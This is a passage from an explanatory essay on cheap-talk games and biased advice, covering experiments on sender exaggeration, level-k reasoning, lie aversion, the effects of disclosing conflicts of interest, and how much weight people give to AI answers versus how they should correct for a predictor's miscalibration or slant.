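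When the sender's bias was 4, that trust left the receivers worse off than they would have been without advice. They earned 65.8 points on average, while a receiver who ignored every message and always chose 5 would have averaged 71.6 whatever the bias. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which applies only to listeners whose beliefs about the adviser are accurate. Carelessness probably explains part of the loss, since the receivers also earned 8 points less than the equilibrium prediction when the bias was 0.5 and senders had little reason to lie.

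The receivers could have gained from the messages by discounting them correctly. When the bias was 4 and the message was "5", the state was 1 in 44% of cases, 3 in 16%, 5 in 29%, and higher in the rest. Most of these messages probably came from senders who had added 4 to a state of 1 or told the truth about a state of 5. On these figures, a receiver who believed the message and chose 5 would earn about 70 points on average, and one who subtracted the whole bias and chose 1 would earn about 69. Because some senders were honest, the best choice was to subtract only half the bias and choose 3, which would earn about 80.

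Cai and Wang found no clear trend in the students' behaviour over 31 rounds. *Cheap Talk Games* (Hsieh and Wang, 2016) found similar behaviour among Taiwanese students. But in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), two senders with private motives addressed the same receiver. These senders exaggerated more over time, and communication broke down. Honest habits may therefore last longer when the receiver knows what the sender wants.

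In *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, Minozzi and Woon (2025) conclude from 25 years of such experiments that people transmit less information as their interests diverge, but that there is little or no support for the theory's main prediction about which messages and actions go together. One reason may be that the players aren't told which words stand for which block of states. It is much easier for a sender to name a number and shade it upwards than to name the interval that contains the state or recommend an action. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) point out in their survey of the experiments that neither of those last two is an obviously natural way to use the messages.

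### Why senders reveal so much

One explanation is that people think only a few steps ahead. In the dose example, the representative adds the bias, the committee subtracts it, the representative adds it again, and so on endlessly. According to the *level-k* account, each player stops somewhere along this chain. The simplest sender tells the truth and the simplest receiver believes it. The next sender expects to be believed and adds the bias, and the next receiver subtracts it. A more sophisticated sender expects the subtraction and adds the bias twice. A mix of these types transmits information even when the theory predicts babbling, because some senders' messages stay close to the truth.

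Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2009), in *Pinocchio's Pupil*, tested this by recording where senders looked. Sixty students at the California Institute of Technology played 45 rounds with states from 1 to 5 and a bias of 0, 1 or 2, and an eye tracker followed 22 of the senders. Senders with a positive bias hardly ever reported the lowest number. Wang and colleagues compare them with Henry Blodget, a Merrill Lynch analyst who never gave an internet stock either of the two worst ratings during the bubble of 1999 to 2001, although he privately disparaged one he was recommending.

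They classified 18% of the senders as truth-tellers, 25% as adding the bias once and 25% as adding it twice. Another 14% responded best to what receivers actually did, and 18% played the equilibrium. Where the senders looked broadly matched these types. Those who added the bias once looked mostly at their payoffs from the true state and from the state plus the bias, while those who added it twice also looked at their payoffs from the state plus twice the bias. Senders spent about five times as long on the payoffs for the true state as on those for any other state, though the receiver couldn't know which state was true. Senders seem to have found it hard to think like someone who didn't know the true state.

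A rival explanation is that people dislike lying. Kartik and colleagues added this dislike to the cheap-talk model, and some evidence supports it. *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking* (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022) describes a 2005 experiment by Uri Gneezy in which people were more likely to pass up the same gain if they had to lie to get it. Wang and colleagues found that senders' pupils widened more when they told bigger lies, which could be a sign of guilt or mental effort.

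Where senders looked suggests that effort, rather than concern for the receiver, kept them from telling bigger lies. When the bias was 2, the lies of senders who looked more at the receiver's payoffs averaged 0.88, compared with 0.71 for the others. If concern for the receiver had held people back, those who paid more attention to the receiver's losses should have lied less. This isn't conclusive, since a calculating sender has to study the receiver's payoffs and a guilty one might prefer not to look.

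Lafky and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the two explanations. A sender saw whether a colour was blue or green and reported a colour to a receiver, who chose among three actions. In equilibrium the receiver should learn nothing from the report. Two students played each role as a team and explained to each other how they thought the team should play, so the researchers could read what each expected the other side to do. Each student also reported private information to the experimenter in a separate task that did not affect anyone else's payoff. Students knew whether each round would count towards their opponent's pay, so any kindness should have shown up only in the rounds that did.

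Most senders who told the truth did so because they expected it to earn them the most. For example, a sender who saw blue and expected to be believed earned the maximum by saying "blue". Honesty in the private task poorly predicted honesty in the game, and senders were equally honest whether or not the round counted for the opponent. So limited strategic thinking explains most of the extra information in this experiment, and conscience explains little of it. But the game was anonymous and the stakes were small, so a doctor talking to a patient might have stronger scruples.

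An adviser who can't bear to lie will stay fairly honest even if listeners become suspicious, but one who tells the truth because they expect to be believed will change their message once they expect listeners to discount it. With the second kind of adviser, a discount that was correct for last year's data may be wrong for the receiver to use this year.

The third explanation is the receiver's credulity. Someone who takes messages at face value gives senders a reason to exaggerate, and the students' losses at a bias of 4 suggest that many receivers did this. But receivers can also give messages too little weight. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lore and Heydari, 2026) cites work in which they did so because they disliked risk or distrusted people in general.

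Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego's experiments, published in 2022, varied how firmly a sender was bound to an announced reporting method. Binding senders should make their messages more informative if they can say anything. It should make their messages less informative if they can withhold facts but not invent them, because sceptical receivers already treat silence as bad news, and a binding method lets the sender stay silent without arousing suspicion. Participants responded in both predicted directions, but some senders paid too little attention to how firmly they were bound.

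### Does it help to disclose the bias?

Telling people about an adviser's bias can leave them worse off, even if they would otherwise trust the adviser too much. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found this in an experiment published in 2005. People guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had a better view of the jar, and some of the advisers earned more when the guess was too high. When the guessers learned about this conflict of interest, they discounted the advice more, but the advisers' exaggeration grew by more than the discount did.

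In the dose example, suppose the representative adds 0.08 to the best dose when the committee doesn't know about the conflict of interest, and the committee subtracts nothing. After disclosure, the representative adds 0.20 and the committee subtracts 0.08. The committee is more careful, but it now sets the dose 0.12 too high instead of 0.08. An adviser might exaggerate more after disclosure to offset the expected discount, or because exaggerating to a listener who has been warned seems more acceptable.

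Kartik and colleagues' model of credulous readers gives another reason to expect this. In it, the adviser overstates more as credulous readers become rarer. If the bias is 0.04 and a disclosure cuts the share of credulous readers from half to one in ten, the overstatement rises from 0.08 to 0.4. Readers who missed the disclosure or didn't understand it are then five times as far off as before.

Li and Madarász argued in 2008 that disclosure can do harm even when everyone reasons perfectly. In Ottaviani's case of the dose game, the bias is equally likely to be upwards or downwards, and only the expert knows which. The errors cancel out, so the committee can take most recommendations at face value. With a bias of 0.12, its expected squared error is about 0.0121. If a rule makes the expert reveal the direction, the committee starts to correct for the bias, the expert starts to exaggerate, and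 only two vague messages remain. The committee's error rises to 0.0352 and the expert's expected loss rises from about 0.005 to about 0.05, so both would prefer that the direction stay secret.

This result depends on the two directions being equally likely. A committee that hears only from manufacturers already knows that they want higher doses, so it has no errors that cancel out. The result also depends on the players reaching the equilibrium, which the students in the experiments did not.

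Both forms of harm occur only if the adviser reacts to the disclosure. A predictor with a fixed prior doesn't react, so disclosure should work better for it than for a human adviser, at least until the next release and as long as people use the disclosure. The listeners in Cain and colleagues' study did adjust after the disclosure, but not enough, and a committee might do the same. If it divided the odds by three instead of nine, it would correct a slanted report of 90% to 75% when the right answer was 50%.

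A general warning may help even less. Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess (2022), in *When Do Sources Persuade?*, invented a news outlet called 24hr Nation and gave 2,497 Americans different information about it. Some read that it had won an award for independent journalism, and later that it met every standard on a checklist. Others read that it had won an "Ignoble Press Award" and severely violated basic standards of credibility. A control group saw only its name and logo. About a week later, the participants who returned read opinion pieces that the outlet had supposedly published.

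The warning lowered people's trust in the outlet by 0.55 points on a five-point scale, and about half of the effect remained some six days after they had last read about the outlet. But it did not reliably make the articles less persuasive. An article in favour of subsidised short-time work raised support for the policy by 0.19 points on a five-point scale in the next survey wave, and the outlet's reputation made no measurable difference. The warning even seemed to make an article in favour of tariffs more persuasive, though that result was less robust. A good reputation had a clearer effect, making the articles for gun rights and tariffs more persuasive than they were for the control group.

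Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess acknowledge that the study may have been too small to detect an interaction. Only 1,635 participants completed all three waves, and the articles had weak effects to begin with, so the warning had little to reduce. The warning also said that the outlet was unreliable but not which way it leaned, so readers had a reason to give its claims less weight but couldn't correct them in a particular direction. Still, the experiment shows that people can come to distrust a source without discounting its arguments, much as the language models in the previous section rejected a suggested answer when asked to judge it but adopted it when solving the problem.

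### When people trust an AI too little

In the studies so far, people have mostly believed advice too much, but other evidence suggests that people who work with AI systems believe them too little. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much weight people give to an AI's answer, using data from an earlier study called ChatBench. Online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning and said how confident they were. They then saw a response from GPT-4o or the weaker Llama 3.1 8B and gave a final answer. The paper uses 2,199 of these cases, from 315 workers.

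In their model, the worker combines two sets of log-odds, one from their own evidence and one from the AI's. If the two sets of evidence have nothing in common, the rule is

final log-odds = own log-odds + *β* × AI's log-odds

The *trust weight* *β* is 1 for a worker who takes the AI's report at face value. Kong and colleagues estimate it at 0.285, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.246 to 0.322. At that estimate, if the AI reports 90% (odds of 9 to 1), a worker with no view of their own acts as if the probability were about 65% (odds of 1.9 to 1).

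This weight has the same form as *H*/(*H* + *S*) in the shrinkage rule for slants of uncertain size, so it shows how large a slant someone would have to suspect to justify it. For the doubtful drugs in that example, a weight of 0.285 would be right if the slant typically multiplied or divided the odds by more than thirty. The AI systems in ChatBench were sometimes wrong, but nobody had slanted them.

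The workers' accuracy still rose from 61% alone to 82% with an AI. Those with GPT-4o reached 85.1%, but they would have done better to copy it, since it was right 88.4% of the time on its own. When they disagreed with GPT-4o, they ended up following it about 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on that question. The rule followed GPT-4o in about 92% of the disagreements and raised accuracy to 87.7%. For the workers with Llama, it lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Those workers could spot some of the AI's mistakes by reading its reasoning, which the rule did not use.

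The low estimate of trust may partly reflect the workers' ignorance of how reliable the AI was on each question, as well as distrust. Kong and colleagues calculate the AI's log-odds from how often it got each question right in up to 50 attempts, but the workers saw one response and no success rate. If they couldn't tell an easy question for GPT-4o from a hard one, they had reason to treat its answers more alike than the model assumes. People also don't always discount advice this much. In Liu and Sinchaisri's forecasting game, participants gave about two-thirds of the weight to the advice.

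By discounting too much, the workers missed a gain of 2.6 points of accuracy. The students who trusted senders with a bias of 4 earned less than they could have alone. The drug example has the same asymmetry, since a committee that overrates *q* gives up gains and one that underrates it can make losses.

### When distrust makes up for another mistake

Too little trust can even be useful, because people also tend to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a worker and an AI are equally capable, each thinks the odds favour an answer by 4 to 1, and the worker already has half of the AI's evidence. Multiplying the odds gives 16 to 1, or 94%, but this counts the shared evidence twice. Kong and colleagues' formula gives each side a weight of 1/(1 + 0.5), or two-thirds, which leads to the correct odds of about 6.3 to 1, or 86%. A worker who ignores the overlap, and so gives their own view full weight,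 gets the same answer if they give the AI a trust weight of one-third.

A worker who ignores the overlap entirely can be less accurate with a sufficiently weak AI than they would be alone. This can happen only if the worker already has more than 1 − *β*/2 of the AI's evidence, where *β* is the weight they give the AI. That threshold is 50% for a fully trusting worker and about 86% for one with a weight of 0.285. Kong and colleagues conclude that full trust isn't always best, and that developers should train AI systems to supply what people lack.

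In ChatBench, though, the overlap was small, about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and the estimate of 0.285 already allows for it. So the workers' distrust protected them from little. Overlap is more worrying with a slanted predictor. If a committee and its predictor have both learned about new drugs from the manufacturer's publications, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

### Doubting accuracy and doubting calibration

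Kong and colleagues show that a user has reason to discount an AI's reported probability if its probabilities are miscalibrated, but not just because it is often wrong.

Suppose the AI's log-odds *ℓ* vary along a bell curve around *τ* when a claim is true and around −*τ* when it is false, with a variance of 2*τ* in both cases. A more capable AI has a larger *τ*. To find out how much a report should move the user, take the logarithm of how many times more probable it is if the claim is true:

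((*ℓ* + *τ*)² − (*ℓ* − *τ*)²) / 4*τ* = *ℓ*

The capability *τ* cancels out. A user who thinks the AI is weak will be surprised to see it report 90%, because a weak AI should rarely have such strong evidence. But if the user still thinks the AI is calibrated, they should expect nine in ten of its 90% reports to be right, and give this one its full weight. Likewise, if two forecasters are calibrated, "90% chance of rain" means the same from the one who says it every day as from the one who says it twice a year.

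A trust weight below 1 therefore makes sense only if the user doubts the AI's calibration and treats its log-odds as too extreme. This applies when the AI reports probabilities. If a predictor gives only a verdict of "safe" or "harmful", its accuracy determines how much that verdict should change the user's odds. At 95% accuracy on both kinds of drug, "safe" multiplies the odds that the drug is safe by 19, and at 80% it multiplies them by 4.

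A slanted prior makes a predictor miscalibrated, so the user is right to discount it, but shrinking the log-odds is the wrong correction. Take the predictor that multiplies the odds of safety by nine, and a user with no other evidence who gives it a trust weight of 0.285. When it reports 90%, the right answer is 50% and the user settles on 65%, which is closer than the report. When it reports 30%, the right answer is about 4.5%, but the user moves up to 44%. The slant raises every report, so the user should lower every report, but shrinking moves them all towards 50%. For the unsafe drugs, this user ends up further from the truth than one who believes the predictor.

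Users need different warnings about a predictor's errors and about its slant. If a predictor's 90% is calibrated, a notice that it makes mistakes gives the user no reason to change that number, and may lead people who already discount too much to discount more. To correct for a slant, the user needs to know which way the predictor leans, on which questions, and roughly by how much.
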